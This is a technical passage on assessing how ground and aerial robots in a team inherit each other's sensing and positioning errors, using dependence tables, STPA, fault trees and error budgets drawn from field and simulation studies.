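# Ground and Aerial Robots That Rely on Each Other's Sensing: How to Assess the Dependence

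## How ground and aerial robots come to depend on each other

An air-ground robot team has at least one unmanned ground vehicle (on wheels, tracks or legs) and at least one unmanned aerial vehicle (a drone). The vehicles share what they observe while they work. Engineers have built such teams for more than twenty years. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) traces them back to robotic blimps that sent pictures to ground robots, which used the pictures to steer. Later teams assessed earthquake damage to historic buildings in Italy and Japan. Search and rescue, radiation mapping and tunnel exploration are other common uses.

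Ground and aerial robots have complementary strengths. A drone at height meets few obstacles, covers ground quickly and sees over walls and vegetation, but it can carry only light sensors and a small computer, and its battery runs down fast. A ground robot carries heavier sensors, runs for longer and gets close enough to do the work, but it is slow, and its view is so low that a bush or a rise in the terrain can block it.

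In *When to Ask for Help*, Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues (2026) measured how much a drone helped an off-road robot in simulation. The robot reached its goal in 167 of 180 trials alone and in 178 of 180 with a drone on call. On the longest route, 563 m, successes rose from 48 to 60 out of 60 trials. However, the simulated drone delivered perfect maps, so these figures show the benefit of a drone that makes no mapping errors.

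Real drones make mistakes, and the ground robot that uses their observations inherits them. The *partner* is the vehicle whose observations the other uses, and the *relying vehicle* uses them to plan or locate itself. An *inherited error* is an error in the relying vehicle's picture of the world that began in its partner's sensing, processing or position. The drone and the ground robot can each take either role.

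### The path of one observation

In a system that Cladera and colleagues built at the University of Pennsylvania, a person types a mission in plain English, such as a request to check some roads for construction work. The ground robot's planner, which calls a large language model, turns the request into a list of things to look for and radios the list to the drone. The map will probably omit any object that is not on the list.

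The drone photographs the ground along preset waypoints. Detection software on board finds and outlines whatever matches the list, with a delay of 3 to 5 seconds. When small objects overload the drone's memory, the team switches to a lighter model that places objects less precisely. Researchers often grade detectors by *average precision* (AP), a score that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. Even good detectors make mistakes. Cladera and colleagues checked one set of 82 detected road links by hand and found that nine were false.

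To turn a detection, which is an outline in a photograph, into a place on the ground, the software needs the drone's position and the exact angle of the drone's camera. A drone has to lean into the wind to hold its place, and Cladera and colleagues warn that the calculated positions can then be several metres off. At a height $h$, an uncorrected tilt error of $\delta$ moves a point directly below the drone by $h \tan\delta$. An error of 5° at 35 m therefore moves the point about 3 m, which could put a ditch on the wrong side of a track. To correct for this, the team combines satellite positions with readings from an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation.

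The result goes into a *shared map*, which one vehicle updates and another uses for planning. Here the map is a graph whose nodes are places, joined by links. When road fills more than a fifth of a photograph, the software adds a node at the road point furthest from the road's edge and links it to the nearest existing node. The planner treats every link as an obstacle-free path.

The drone can then send the graph only when it is in radio range of the ground robot, so after a set time it stops exploring and flies towards the ground robot's last recorded position. The ground robot's copy is therefore as old as the last contact. A survey, *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), calls this arrangement the "scout-actor" pattern and identifies its reliance on a slowly updated world as the main bottleneck.

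The new data must then be placed correctly relative to the ground robot. This requires the *relative pose*, the position and orientation of one vehicle as seen from the other. The Pennsylvania vehicles obtain it indirectly, through satellite coordinates, but the ground robot uses a satellite fix only for its starting point. It then tracks its own movement by lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. In one run with a map made from satellite images, leaves blowing around the scanner disrupted the tracking, which never recovered. From then on, even a flawless map would have shown every road in the wrong place relative to the robot.

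Combining two vehicles' data is called *fusion*, and its types differ in what the vehicles exchange. In early fusion they exchange raw sensor readings. In intermediate fusion they exchange features, the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes from those readings. In late fusion they exchange lists of detected objects. The Pennsylvania graph is closest to late fusion. Its advantage is that it takes up only 12 to 17 kilobytes after a kilometre of flight, compared with 530 to 699 kilobytes for the map image that an earlier system sent. The disadvantage is that the drone doesn't send its photographs.

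The ground robot's planner picks a route through the graph. A validation step screens each plan, but its spatial checks depend on the perception used to build the map, so a false link can pass. If the robot cannot cross a link within a time limit, the planner deletes that link, which happened 8 times in one demonstration and 15 times in another. But the robot's sensors did not detect kerbs, so it tried to drive over them and a safety operator had to take control.

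The drone's map had faults, but the ground robot needed it. In a mock chemical-spill mission, the team succeeded in five of six runs, while the same ground robot failed all three of its runs without any map.

### Terrain from the air, position from the ground

Most commonly, the ground robot plans on terrain that the drone has mapped. Samineni and colleagues have the drone do this on request. The ground robot's planner generates 128 candidate motions covering the next four seconds and scores them by their chance of staying clear of obstacles. If the score stays low for two seconds, the software recalculates it twice, once with the uncertain patches of the map marked free and once with them marked occupied. If either change raises the score enough, and some further conditions hold, the software sends the drone a request. The drone photographs the area, a neural network estimates the height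 of everything in the picture, and anything more than 0.5 m above the ground goes onto the obstacle map. This threshold catches bushes and boulders, but this layer of the map would not show a ditch, which lies below ground level.

In field trials, the robot sent eight requests and received six maps. The other two requests failed because of network problems. The robot resumed driving after receiving each map, but this is only limited evidence that the maps were accurate, since a wrong map that showed open ground would also have got it moving.

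NASA's Perseverance rover and Ingenuity helicopter worked in a similar way on Mars, except that people interpreted the helicopter's pictures for the rover. According to JPL's *NASA's Mars Helicopter Reveals Intriguing Terrain for Rover Team* (2021), the rover's self-driving software avoided rocks well but could not detect sand, so human drivers marked keep-out zones around areas that might trap the rover. The helicopter's pictures, taken from about 10 m up, gave the drivers far more detail than the usual orbital images. According to JPL's *My Favorite Martian Image* (2021), the team searched another set of pictures a month later for safe routes into and out of an area called South Séítah. The drivers had days to look at the pictures before committing the rover. An autonomous robot team on Earth has no drivers to make that check.

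Underground, the drone depends on the ground robot. Satellite signals do not reach tunnels, and a drone that carries its own mapping equipment cannot stay up for long. A group at West Virginia University therefore had the ground robot both map the tunnel and track the drone. *Field-Testing of a UAV-UGV Team for GNSS-Denied Navigation in Subterranean Environments* (Gross, De Petrillo and colleagues, 2019) reports three flights near a parked ground robot in a 36 m wind tunnel. The median error in the drone's estimated position was below 1 m on every flight, but the largest errors were between 10 and 18 m. Errors grew when the ground robot's scanner and camera supplied no position fixes.

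Akhihiero, Olawoye and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Localization for GNSS-Denied Subterranean Navigation*, let both vehicles move. A pair of radios measures the distance between them. Software on the ground robot searches the laser scan at about that distance for a cluster of points with the right size, shape and height, and takes the centre of the cluster as the drone. It then converts this relative position, $r$, into map coordinates:

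$$p_{\text{drone}} = p_{\text{ground}} + R\,r$$

Here $p$ is a position on the map and $R$ is the rotation given by the ground robot's orientation. Any error in the ground robot's position causes an equal error in the drone's estimated position. An error in the ground robot's heading causes a position error that grows with the distance between the robots. At 10 m, a 2° heading error adds 0.35 m.

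The ground robot's position had a root-mean-square error of 0.4 m in these tests and was at one point nearly 1 m out. The software that merges the measurements weights each one according to its *variance*, or expected squared error. For the laser fixes, the team assumed a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.2 m along each axis, or about 0.35 m in three dimensions. An error of 1 m is almost three times that, but the software keeps using the same figure when such an error occurs. The radio distances also depend on the ground robot's position, so an error in that position can affect both the laser and radio measurements. *Covariance* measures how much two errors vary together.

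With every sensor in use, the drone's position error fell below 1 m. But a motion-capture system guided the drone in a room of about 10 by 5 m, so the experiment measured the inherited error without testing how a drone would fly on the position estimate. The idea has since spread to legged robots and very small drones, the subject of *Towards Quadruped-Provided Localization and Active Tracking for Micro-UAVs* (2026).

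In some teams, the ground and aerial robots depend on each other. *Fly, Track, Land* (2026) describes drones that improve a ground robot's perception and planning while the ground robot carries or powers them. To dock, such a drone has to locate itself relative to the ground robot, because satellite positioning, typically accurate to 1 to 3 m, is too coarse.

*Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (Miller, Cladera and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose robots depend on each other more closely. Its ground robots, which drove 17.3 km autonomously in field experiments, plan on the drone's map and find their position by matching laser scans against it. In an earlier version, described in *Stronger Together* (Miller, Cladera and colleagues, 2022), only the drone navigated by GPS. The ground robots report their positions and goals, and the drone uses the latest report to find them again.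 A distorted map could therefore shift a ground robot's position estimate, which could send the drone to the wrong place and delay the update that would have corrected the map.

Both vehicles can also go wrong for reasons other than mutual dependence. A *common cause* is one condition or defect that makes both fail, and a *coincident failure* occurs when both are wrong about the same thing at the same time. The two Pennsylvania vehicles find objects with the same detector, Grounding DINO, and carry the same model of satellite receiver. If the detector tends to miss a certain kind of object, a second look from the ground may add little.

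### Trustworthiness, and what the relying vehicle cannot observe

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) describes trust as an attitude towards a system that people gain and lose over time. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) treats it as the outcome of an objective assessment against suitable standards, covering qualities such as reliability, robustness and security. An operator may trust a team of robots that isn't trustworthy, for example after watching ten smooth missions by a team that would fail in windy weather.

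A claim that a system is trustworthy must state its *operating conditions*, meaning the terrain, weather, altitude, range and communication limits within which it holds. It also needs an *assurance case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in those conditions. In an air-ground team, the claim has to cover both vehicles together, because two vehicles that each pass their own tests can still send each other misleading data.

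All sensors make errors, and engineers have long designed around them. A robot's own scanner is mounted in a known position, and its raw readings are available, often with signs of trouble such as weak returns. Other sensors on the same robot can also measure the same spot at the same moment. A partner's report usually comes without any of these safeguards. Miller and colleagues (2024) distinguish the internal map a robot builds from the shared map it sends, which contains only part of the robot's information. Compression makes sharing practical, but it can also remove the evidence a receiver could have used to judge the report.

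A stated confidence does not repair the loss. Suppose the ground robot's estimate of some terrain cost has variance $\sigma_g^2$ and the drone's has $\sigma_d^2$. The standard rule for merging them, valid when the covariance of their errors is zero, gives a combined variance $\sigma^2$ of

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_g^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_d^2}$$

The formula for the combined variance doesn't include the estimates, so the variance falls even when the two vehicles contradict each other. Samineni and colleagues merge terrain costs by this kind of weighting. In one field example, adding the drone's map lowered the uncertainty measure from above 0.75 to 0.19, but a wrong map with low stated uncertainty would also have lowered it.

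A vehicle can check another's map by direct observation only for things its own sensors can detect. Robohub's *Air and ground robot collaborate to map and safely navigate* (2015) describes an ETH Zurich team's legged robot that planned on a drone's elevation map and updated the map with its own laser as it walked. This works for hazards that the laser can detect in time. But Cladera and colleagues gave their ground robot a prior map in some experiments largely to keep it away from ditches, which it could not detect at all, so it could not use its own sensors to check the information it most needed from the map.

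A *runtime monitor* is software that checks a condition during operation, such as whether the last map is recent enough, and triggers a response when the condition no longer holds. The response is often a *fallback*, the reduced behaviour a vehicle switches to when it can no longer rely on its partner. Some systems also keep a *trust score*, a number updated during operation that indicates how far to believe a partner's reports. It does not measure a person's trust or the partner's trustworthiness. Engineers can test all of these by *fault injection*, deliberately introducing errors, delays or losses and observing the result.

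### An example team

A small invented team makes the dependence concrete. Its numbers are illustrative and describe no real vehicle.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Ground robot's speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Reaction time before braking | 0.5 s |
| Braking deceleration | 2 m/s² |
| Distance at which the ground robot sees a drop in the ground | 1 m |
| Distance the drone scouts ahead | 60 m |
| Share of drops the drone misses | 5% |
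| Drops on the route | 20 |

The ground robot travels 0.75 m before its brakes engage and another $1.5^2/(2 \times 2) \approx 0.56$ m while braking, so it needs about 1.31 m to stop. It detects a drop from 1 m away, so with only its own sensors, it reaches the edge still moving at about 1.1 m/s.

The drone easily makes up for this when it reports a drop. The ground robot takes 40 seconds to drive 60 metres, which is ample time to replan even with a detection delay like the one in Pennsylvania. But at a miss rate of 5%, the drone will overlook an average of one of the 20 drops on a run. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one on a given run is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The ground robot gets no warning of a miss, because its map leaves a missed drop blank, just as it does solid ground.

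## Listing what each vehicle takes from the other and what could go wrong

In the example team, if the drone misses a drop in the ground, the ground robot is in danger but the drone is not. An engineer who assessed only the drone might record the miss as a small loss of map quality, and one who assessed only the ground robot might assume the map is correct. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat describe this problem in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, drawing on their work on a quarry where driverless machines haul gravel. A fault that is harmless in the machine where it starts can cause an accident in another machine that receives the data. An assessor therefore begins with what passes between the vehicles.

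### The dependence table

A *dependence table* has one row for each item that one vehicle produces and the other uses. Each row lists the decision that depends on the item, how fresh and accurate the item must be, whether the receiving vehicle can check it, and what happens if it is wrong, late or missing.

Most of the rows come from the list of radio messages. In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart and colleagues diagrammed the messages between quarry machines and wrote a short program to copy each message's name, sender and receiver into a table. Engineers then filled in the rest by hand. But some rows don't correspond to any message. For example, if a ground robot drives over any cell that its map leaves blank, it treats silence from the drone as permission to proceed.

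The tables below describe the example team with three additions. The drone sends an "area clear" message after scouting each stretch of ground. It gets its position from the ground robot, as in the West Virginia tunnel experiments. The ground robot corrects its own position by matching laser scans against the drone's map, as the SPOMP robots do.

| Item | From → to | Decision it feeds | Freshness and accuracy needed | Can the user check it? |
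|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain map | Drone → ground robot | Which way to drive; where the robot is on the map | Covers each cell before the robot is 1.31 m from it; errors smaller than the clearance kept from edges | Partly: it sees drops only from 1 m |
| Drop report | Drone → ground robot | Where to stop or turn | Arrives within 39 s for a drop 60 m ahead | Too late at 1.5 m/s |
| "Area clear" message | Drone → ground robot | Whether to enter at full speed | Newer than any event that could have changed the ground | Not for drops |
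| Position fix | Ground robot → drone | Where to put the drone's detections on the map | Matches the time of the photograph; at 60 m, each degree of heading error adds about 1 m | Only with another source, such as satellite positioning |
| Next goal | Ground robot → drone | Which ground to scout | Less than a few seconds old, since the robot moves 1.5 m every second | Partly, if the drone can see the robot |

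| Item | If wrong | If late | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain map | Robot plans across a drop or avoids safe ground | Robot follows an outdated route | Robot has only its own sensors |
| Drop report | Robot steers around the wrong spot | Robot is already too close to stop | Cell stays blank, like solid ground |
| "Area clear" message | Robot enters at full speed | Robot waits, or enters ground that has since changed | Robot waits |
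| Position fix | Drone puts its detections in the wrong place | Drone places new photographs by an old position | Drone's position estimate drifts |
| Next goal | Drone scouts the wrong area | Drone scouts ground already crossed | Robot outruns the map |

The ground robot would take 39 seconds to cover the distance left before it must react, $(60 - 1.31)/1.5$. Position errors reduce this margin. If the reported edge could be $e$ metres from the real one, the ground robot must begin stopping $1.31 + e$ metres before the reported edge. The 3 m error from an uncorrected camera tilt would raise that distance to 4.31 m.

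The drop report and the "area clear" message carry nearly the same information, but losing a drop report leaves the route open, while losing an "area clear" message keeps it closed. A designer can therefore make radio failures much less dangerous by having the ground robot wait for "area clear", though the robot will stop more often. Waiting doesn't help with the 5% of drops that the drone overlooks, because the drone would send "area clear" anyway.

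Analysts can fill in the last three columns using guide words from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Baumgart and colleagues used NO, LATE and MORE, and added INCORRECT for a message that arrives on time and at the right length but with the wrong contents. MORE led them to consider a site with more machines than its designers had planned for.

Their later table also has a location column. A machine that moves unexpectedly can kill someone in a maintenance area, but at a charging station it is more likely to damage the charger. Baumgart and colleagues rated the severity of risks to people 9 out of 10 and that of a halt in production 6. Likewise, a false "area clear" message matters much more beside a collapsed floor than on a lawn.

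The column on checking needs particular care because a vehicle can check a command without checking the information behind it. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a small vehicle with no camera that relies on another robot's sensing. Software tests each command against the vehicle's own motion, its limits and the states it could reach. These tests can block a dangerous manoeuvre near a known obstacle, but they cannot reveal an obstacle the other robot missed. According to the paper, most designs for shared perception omit formal safety checks for the receiver, neglect the conversion and timing of the data, or assume that communication works equally well in both directions.

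Some analysts also score each dependence. In *Effectiveness Analysis for Unmanned Emergency Supplies Delivery System of Systems*, Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rate its strength, which is how much the supplier adds to the user's performance, and its criticality, which is how much a poor supplier limits that performance. In their model of disaster relief, making drones depend on ground vehicles for relays and charging raised the team's effectiveness when the vehicles performed moderately well. But these scores measure how much work the team gets done, not safety, so a dependence can score well even if it could cause a robot to drive over an edge.

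### From a table row to its causes

The table shows which items could cause harm, and *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) helps an analyst work out how. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson, who developed the method, bases it on a model of accidents that covers more than component failures. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that the model includes accidents in which working components interact unsafely. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions and then looks for scenarios that lead to a loss.

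Suppose the ground robot enters a cell that is marked clear but contains a drop. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as an injury to a rescue worker below or the destruction of the robot. A guide from VTT, a Finnish research organisation, defines a *hazard* as a system state that precedes a loss and that designers can eliminate or control. The hazard here is that the robot is moving towards a drop less than 1.31 m away. The drop itself isn't a hazard under this definition, because the designers cannot remove it from the site.

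The *control structure* is a diagram of commands and the information that comes back. In the example team, an operator gives the ground robot's planner a mission. The planner sends driving commands to the motors and goals to the drone. Information comes back from the robot's own sensors and the drone's map.

Each controller also has a *process model*, its stored description of what it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows how a wrong process model can cause an accident, using the example of a spacecraft lander. The lander's legs vibrated as they deployed, producing a touchdown signal in mid-air. The computer's process model changed to "on the ground", so the computer disabled the thrusters and the lander crashed. In the ground robot, the planner's process model includes the map, which the drone supplies.

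The analyst next takes a command and considers how it could be unsafe. For "drive into the next cell", the possibilities include:

- The planner doesn't give the command, and the robot stays where rubble is about to fall.
- The planner gives it when the cell holds a drop.
- The planner gives it too early, before the drone has scouted the cell.
- The planner keeps giving it for too long, and the robot continues past the edge of the mapped area.

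The last step is to find causes. Some causes of the command to enter a cell with a drop lie in the drone's sensing. Leaves or shadow may hide the drop, or the detector may never have learned to recognise drops. The drone's definition of "clear" may also rule out too few hazards. For example, the obstacle layer in Samineni and colleagues' system leaves out ditches.

Other causes are position errors. The drone may see the drop but map it to a neighbouring cell because of an error in its camera angle or in the position fix it received. Or the map may show the drop in the right place while the ground robot's estimate of its own position is wrong.

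Timing can also cause the failure. The ground may have collapsed after the drone flew over it. The drone may have reported the drop during a radio outage longer than 39 seconds. Or the software may have replaced a newer map with an older one that arrived late.

These scenarios lead to *safety constraints*, requirements that the design must enforce. In the example team, the map would have to distinguish "scouted and clear" from "not scouted" and record when each cell was last observed. "Clear" would cover only the types of hazard that the drone has shown it can detect. An engineer can test each of these constraints, whereas "the drone must provide an accurate map" is too vague to test.

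### Failure modes analysis and fault trees

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst starts with the individual components and lists the ways each could fail, the causes, the effects and their severity. An FMEA of the drone would include a blurred camera lens, a dead radio and a faulty inertial sensor. The method is good for finding parts that need improvement or a backup. However, if the analyst follows the effects only as far as the drone, a blurred lens will get a low severity rating because the drone can keep flying.

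A *fault tree* works downwards from one unwanted event. The analyst joins its possible causes with OR gates, where any one cause is enough, and AND gates, where all of them must occur. The analyst can calculate the probability of the top event if the probabilities of the lowest causes are known.

The example ground robot approaches a drop without warning if the drone misses it or if the report gets lost. Suppose that 1% of reports get lost, independently of the drone's 5% miss rate. The chance of no warning for a given drop is then

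$$1 - (1 - 0.05)(1 - 0.01) = 0.0595$$

Over 20 drops, the chance of meeting at least one without warning rises from 64% to about 71%. Adding an AND gate with the condition that the ground robot fails to stop by itself doesn't reduce this result, because at 1.5 m/s the robot always fails to stop within the 1 m that it can see. Where a second safeguard does work, multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, which they don't if a common cause can disable both.

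Suppose nothing breaks, but the drone gives directions relative to true north and the ground robot interprets them relative to magnetic north, in a place where the two differ by 5°. The ground robot then places a drop 60 m away about 5 m from its real position. Both vehicles meet their specifications and pass their own tests, so an FMEA of either vehicle has no failed component to start from. A fault tree has no failure rate for the mismatch unless someone has thought of it.

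Analysts can extend the older methods to cover some of these cases. Baumgart and colleagues, for example, combined FMEA with HAZOP and gave the communication channels their own rows alongside the machines. Combining methods is common in robotics. *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis* (Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that used FMEA and fault trees together on a surgical robot.

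The evidence that STPA finds more is suggestive, though much of it comes from people close to the method. Leveson (2003), who developed STPA, judged an STPA analysis more comprehensive than a fault tree in one comparison. The quarry engineers, who tried it independently, were less satisfied. *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, 2018) reports that STPA had inadequacies when applied to the quarry, and that certifying each machine does not make the combined system safe. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, which uses the same quarry, questions whether the method can capture behaviour that emerges only when the machines work together.

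*Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (2023) points out that STPA also has trouble giving a probability for a hazard. For an air-ground team, a reasonable approach is to use STPA to find the scenarios, FMEA to find the component failures that contribute to them, and a fault tree for the parts that have measured rates. The scenarios without rates still need safety constraints, and leaving these scenarios out of the tree would treat their probability as zero.

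### What analysts and field teams have found

The quarry analysis shows how a hazard can arise between two machines that each work properly. Engineers considered two message sequences for transferring a driverless hauler from the central fleet controller to a person with a remote control. Baumgart and colleagues found the same gap in both. The hauler could disconnect from the fleet controller before connecting to the remote control, and in the worst case would then have no working emergency stop. An air-ground team could have a similar gap when a fresh drone replaces one with a low battery. If the first drone leaves before the second has taken over the map, neither drone is monitoring the ground ahead.

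Kopeikin (2024) extended STPA to look for such problems systematically. The extension, STPA-Teaming, examines combinations of commands from several controllers, including gaps, overlaps and transfers of authority. Kopeikin used it on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis might find something new with any method. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied the extension to aircraft that must keep their lasers pointed at each other to communicate, and found flaws in coordination as well as component failures.

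People can also contribute to failures. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied another extension of STPA to a Norwegian military course in which operators managed up to three drones. Observers recorded lost radio contact and depleted batteries. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague's message was an order, and frequent alerts such as "new detection" led them to miss other cues. An assessor should therefore add the operator to the dependence table wherever a person must read a report and act on it.

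*Challenges and Opportunities for Large-Scale Exploration with Air-Ground Teams using Semantics* (Cladera, Miller et al., 2024) describes field experiments from the SPOMP project with one drone and three ground robots on sites of up to 15.7 hectares. The ground robots reached 49 of 51 goals, but one planned a path across grass where leaves and vegetation hid a pitfall. It got stuck and could not continue its mission.

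This accident resembles the STPA example, and the account mentions no broken component. The drone's software sorted the ground into six classes, including road, grass and building, but had no class for holes, so "grass" could be the correct label for a cell that was unsafe to enter. The robot's local planner and motion controller also did not adjust to how passable the terrain was thought to be. Cladera and colleagues recommend slower, more cautious driving in uncertain areas. They add that grass is usually safe to cross but may hide ditches in autumn, so a map class that worked in summer tests may need reassessing a few months later.

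People most often took control because of moving obstacles, including other robots in the team. The dependence table should therefore include the positions that robots use to avoid each other, even if nobody thinks of these as sensing data. The chance that at least one robot fails grows with the size of the team. If four robots each have an independent 5% chance of failing during a mission, that chance is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Whether a failure stops the mission depends on which other robots need the failed robot's data.

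### Finding loops

A loop exists when A relies on B and B relies, directly or through other items, on A. To find one, an assessor can draw the table as a diagram, with a node for each item and an arrow from each item to anything the software calculates from it. Each vehicle's own position estimate also needs a node. The assessor then deletes every node that has no arrows coming in or no arrows going out, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. If any nodes remain, there is a loop.

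In the example team, the next goal has no outgoing arrow, so it goes first. The drop report and the "area clear" message fed only the next goal, so they go too. Three nodes remain:

ground robot's position → drone's position fix → terrain map → ground robot's position

Suppose the ground robot's estimated position is 1 m too far east. The drone's position fix inherits that error, so the drone maps new terrain 1 m too far east. When the ground robot matches its laser scan against this terrain, the drone's map appears to confirm the wrong position because it contains the ground robot's own error.

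An assessor who checks the table one row at a time can miss this, because each step may add almost no error. In a fault tree, "ground robot misplaced" leads to "map misplaced", then to "drone misplaced", and then back to "ground robot misplaced", so the branch never ends. The assessor has to analyse and test the three items together. A later section covers the mathematics of information that returns to its source. Where possible, the designer can break the loop with an outside measurement, such as a satellite fix for the drone. Satellite fixes aren't available in a tunnel, so the team might need surveyed markers there.

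Loops can also involve waiting. The drone might wait for a new position fix before it maps the next area, while the ground robot waits for that map before it drives back into range to give the fix. Neither would ever move. Schnakenbeck, Sieber and colleagues (2024), in *Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen*, look for such deadlocks before a mission by model checking, in which software explores the possible sequences of events in a formal model of the plan. One kind of requirement they check has the form

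$$AG(\psi_1 \rightarrow AF\,\psi_2)$$

It means that whenever $\psi_1$ happens, $\psi_2$ must eventually follow, whichever way events unfold. For the example team, $\psi_1$ could be "the ground robot requests a map" and $\psi_2$ could be "the map arrives". The result applies only to events in the model, so a model that assumes a working radio will not reveal a deadlock caused by a lost message. Schnakenbeck and colleagues also give the vehicles safety rules to apply during the mission, because planners cannot anticipate everything.

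## How large the inherited errors are

The dependence table sets out how accurate each item must be. An *error budget* estimates how accurate it will be by listing the sources of error in a report, giving each a size and adding up the sizes. For the reported position of an object, the main sources are the relative pose, the age of the report and the detector.

### Adding up the errors

As in the tunnel experiments, a position error carries over in full, while the effect of a heading error grows with distance. If the heading is wrong by an angle $\theta$, an object at range $R$ moves sideways by

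$$e_{\text{heading}} = R\tan\theta$$

Delay matters when the object moves. If its speed is $v$ and the report is $\Delta t$ old, the object is now

$$e_{\text{delay}} = v\,\Delta t$$

away from where the report puts it.

Suppose the example team has a heading error of 1.5°, a position error of 0.5 m and a report that is 1 s old. The table gives the error budget for a person walking at 2 m/s and a drop in the ground, both 60 m away.

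| Source of error | Person (m) | Drop (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Heading: $60\tan 1.5°$ | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Delay: speed × 1 s | 2.00 | 0 |
| Position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Root sum of squares | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Plain sum | 4.1 | 2.1 |

The delay term is zero for the drop only if the report uses map coordinates. If the report instead gives the drop's distance ahead of the ground robot, the robot's movement adds 1.5 m of error for every second of delay.

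The two totals differ a good deal, and the right one depends on how the errors behave. For two errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ along the same line, the variance of their sum is

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\,\text{cov}$$

where cov is their covariance. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the total is the root sum of squares. If they always rise and fall together, the covariance is $\sigma_1\sigma_2$ and the total is the plain sum. The plain sum is also the right choice when each figure is an upper limit and nothing prevents all the errors from pointing the same way.

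Some errors in an air-ground team are constant rather than random. A compass mounted 1.5° off true shifts every object in the same direction all day. A late report of someone walking steadily always puts them behind their real position. An assessor can add constant errors directly and combine only the random ones by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the delay error is constant and the other two are random, the total error in the person's position is $2 + \sqrt{1.57^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 3.6 m.

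Each of these totals can be a guaranteed maximum only if its inputs are maximum errors. If the three figures for the person are standard deviations of independent, normally distributed errors along one line, the actual error exceeds 2.6 m about a third of the time and 4.1 m about 12% of the time.

If the errors are combined as a plain sum, the ground robot must begin stopping about 3.4 m before the reported edge of the drop, instead of 1.31 m. The drone scouts 60 m ahead, so the robot still has plenty of room to stop, as long as the drone reports the drop.

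The detector adds its own position error, but missed objects are often the bigger problem. Wu and Bai (2026), in *FFBL-Coop*, tested a system that combines simulated images from a drone and a ground vehicle. It placed the centres of the cars it found with an average error of 0.29 m. That average leaves out the worst position errors, because it covers only detections close enough to a real car to count as correct. The system found 4,982 cars, missed 1,790 and reported 669 that weren't there. These counts cover many video frames, so one car can be counted many times.

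A miss has no position error to add to the sum, so the budget needs a separate line for the probability of a miss. The example drone misses 5% of drops, and no amount of extra stopping distance compensates for those misses.

### How well vehicles know their relative pose

A heading error of 1.5° may be optimistic for small robots. *Radio-based Multi-Robot Odometry and Relative Localization* (2025) reports experiments with a real drone and ground robot 0.5 to 10 m apart. The drone's position error was 1.0 to 1.5 m, and its angular error was 5.7° to 27.5°. If all of that angle were heading error, an object 10 m away would be misplaced by 1 to 5 m, and one 60 m away by 6 to 31 m.

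A small position error can accompany a large heading error. In one test in *Semi-distributed Cross-modal Air-Ground Relative Localization* (2025), with parts of the method switched off, the position error was 0.19 m but the heading error was 6.4°. That heading error alone would misplace an object 60 m away by nearly 7 m. An assessor who receives only a "localisation accuracy" in metres should therefore also ask for the heading error.

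### Delay and altitude in simulation

The budget gives an error in metres. To measure how such errors affect detection, researchers run a detector on both vehicles' data and compare its output with the actual objects. In *Griffin*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in simulation, which let them change one condition at a time.

The 205 scenes come from a driving simulator linked to a drone simulator. Each lasts about 15 seconds and has an urban or suburban setting. The ground vehicle had four cameras and a laser scanner. The drone had five cameras and flew up to 20 m ahead, in winds of up to 9 m/s. It stayed about 25 m above the vehicle in one set of scenes and about 40 m above it in another. In the largest set, its height varied from 20 to 60 m.

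The detectors used only the cameras. Wang and colleagues compared early and late fusion with their own instance-level method, a kind of intermediate fusion in which the drone sends a position and a set of features for each likely object. The table shows AP for cars in the 25 m scenes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | No delay | 200 ms | 400 ms | Data sent per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle alone | 36.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 | none |
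| Early fusion | 62.6 | 51.0 | 41.6 | about 300 MB |
| Instance-level fusion | 41.2 | 39.6 | 37.3 | about 600 kB |
| Late fusion | 37.7 | 36.3 | 33.9 | about 10 kB |

Early fusion gained the most from the drone. It also lost the most to delay, with its score falling by a third at 400 ms. It still scored higher than the ground vehicle alone, but few radios could carry the amount of data it needs. Late fusion had gained only about one point from the drone, and a 200 ms delay eliminated that gain.

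Old or misplaced detections from a partner can add objects that aren't there, which can lower the vehicle's score below what it achieves alone. If the drone reports a car 3 m from where the ground vehicle finds the same car, the software may list two cars. The extra one counts as a false detection, and in a working vehicle it could make a clear route appear blocked.

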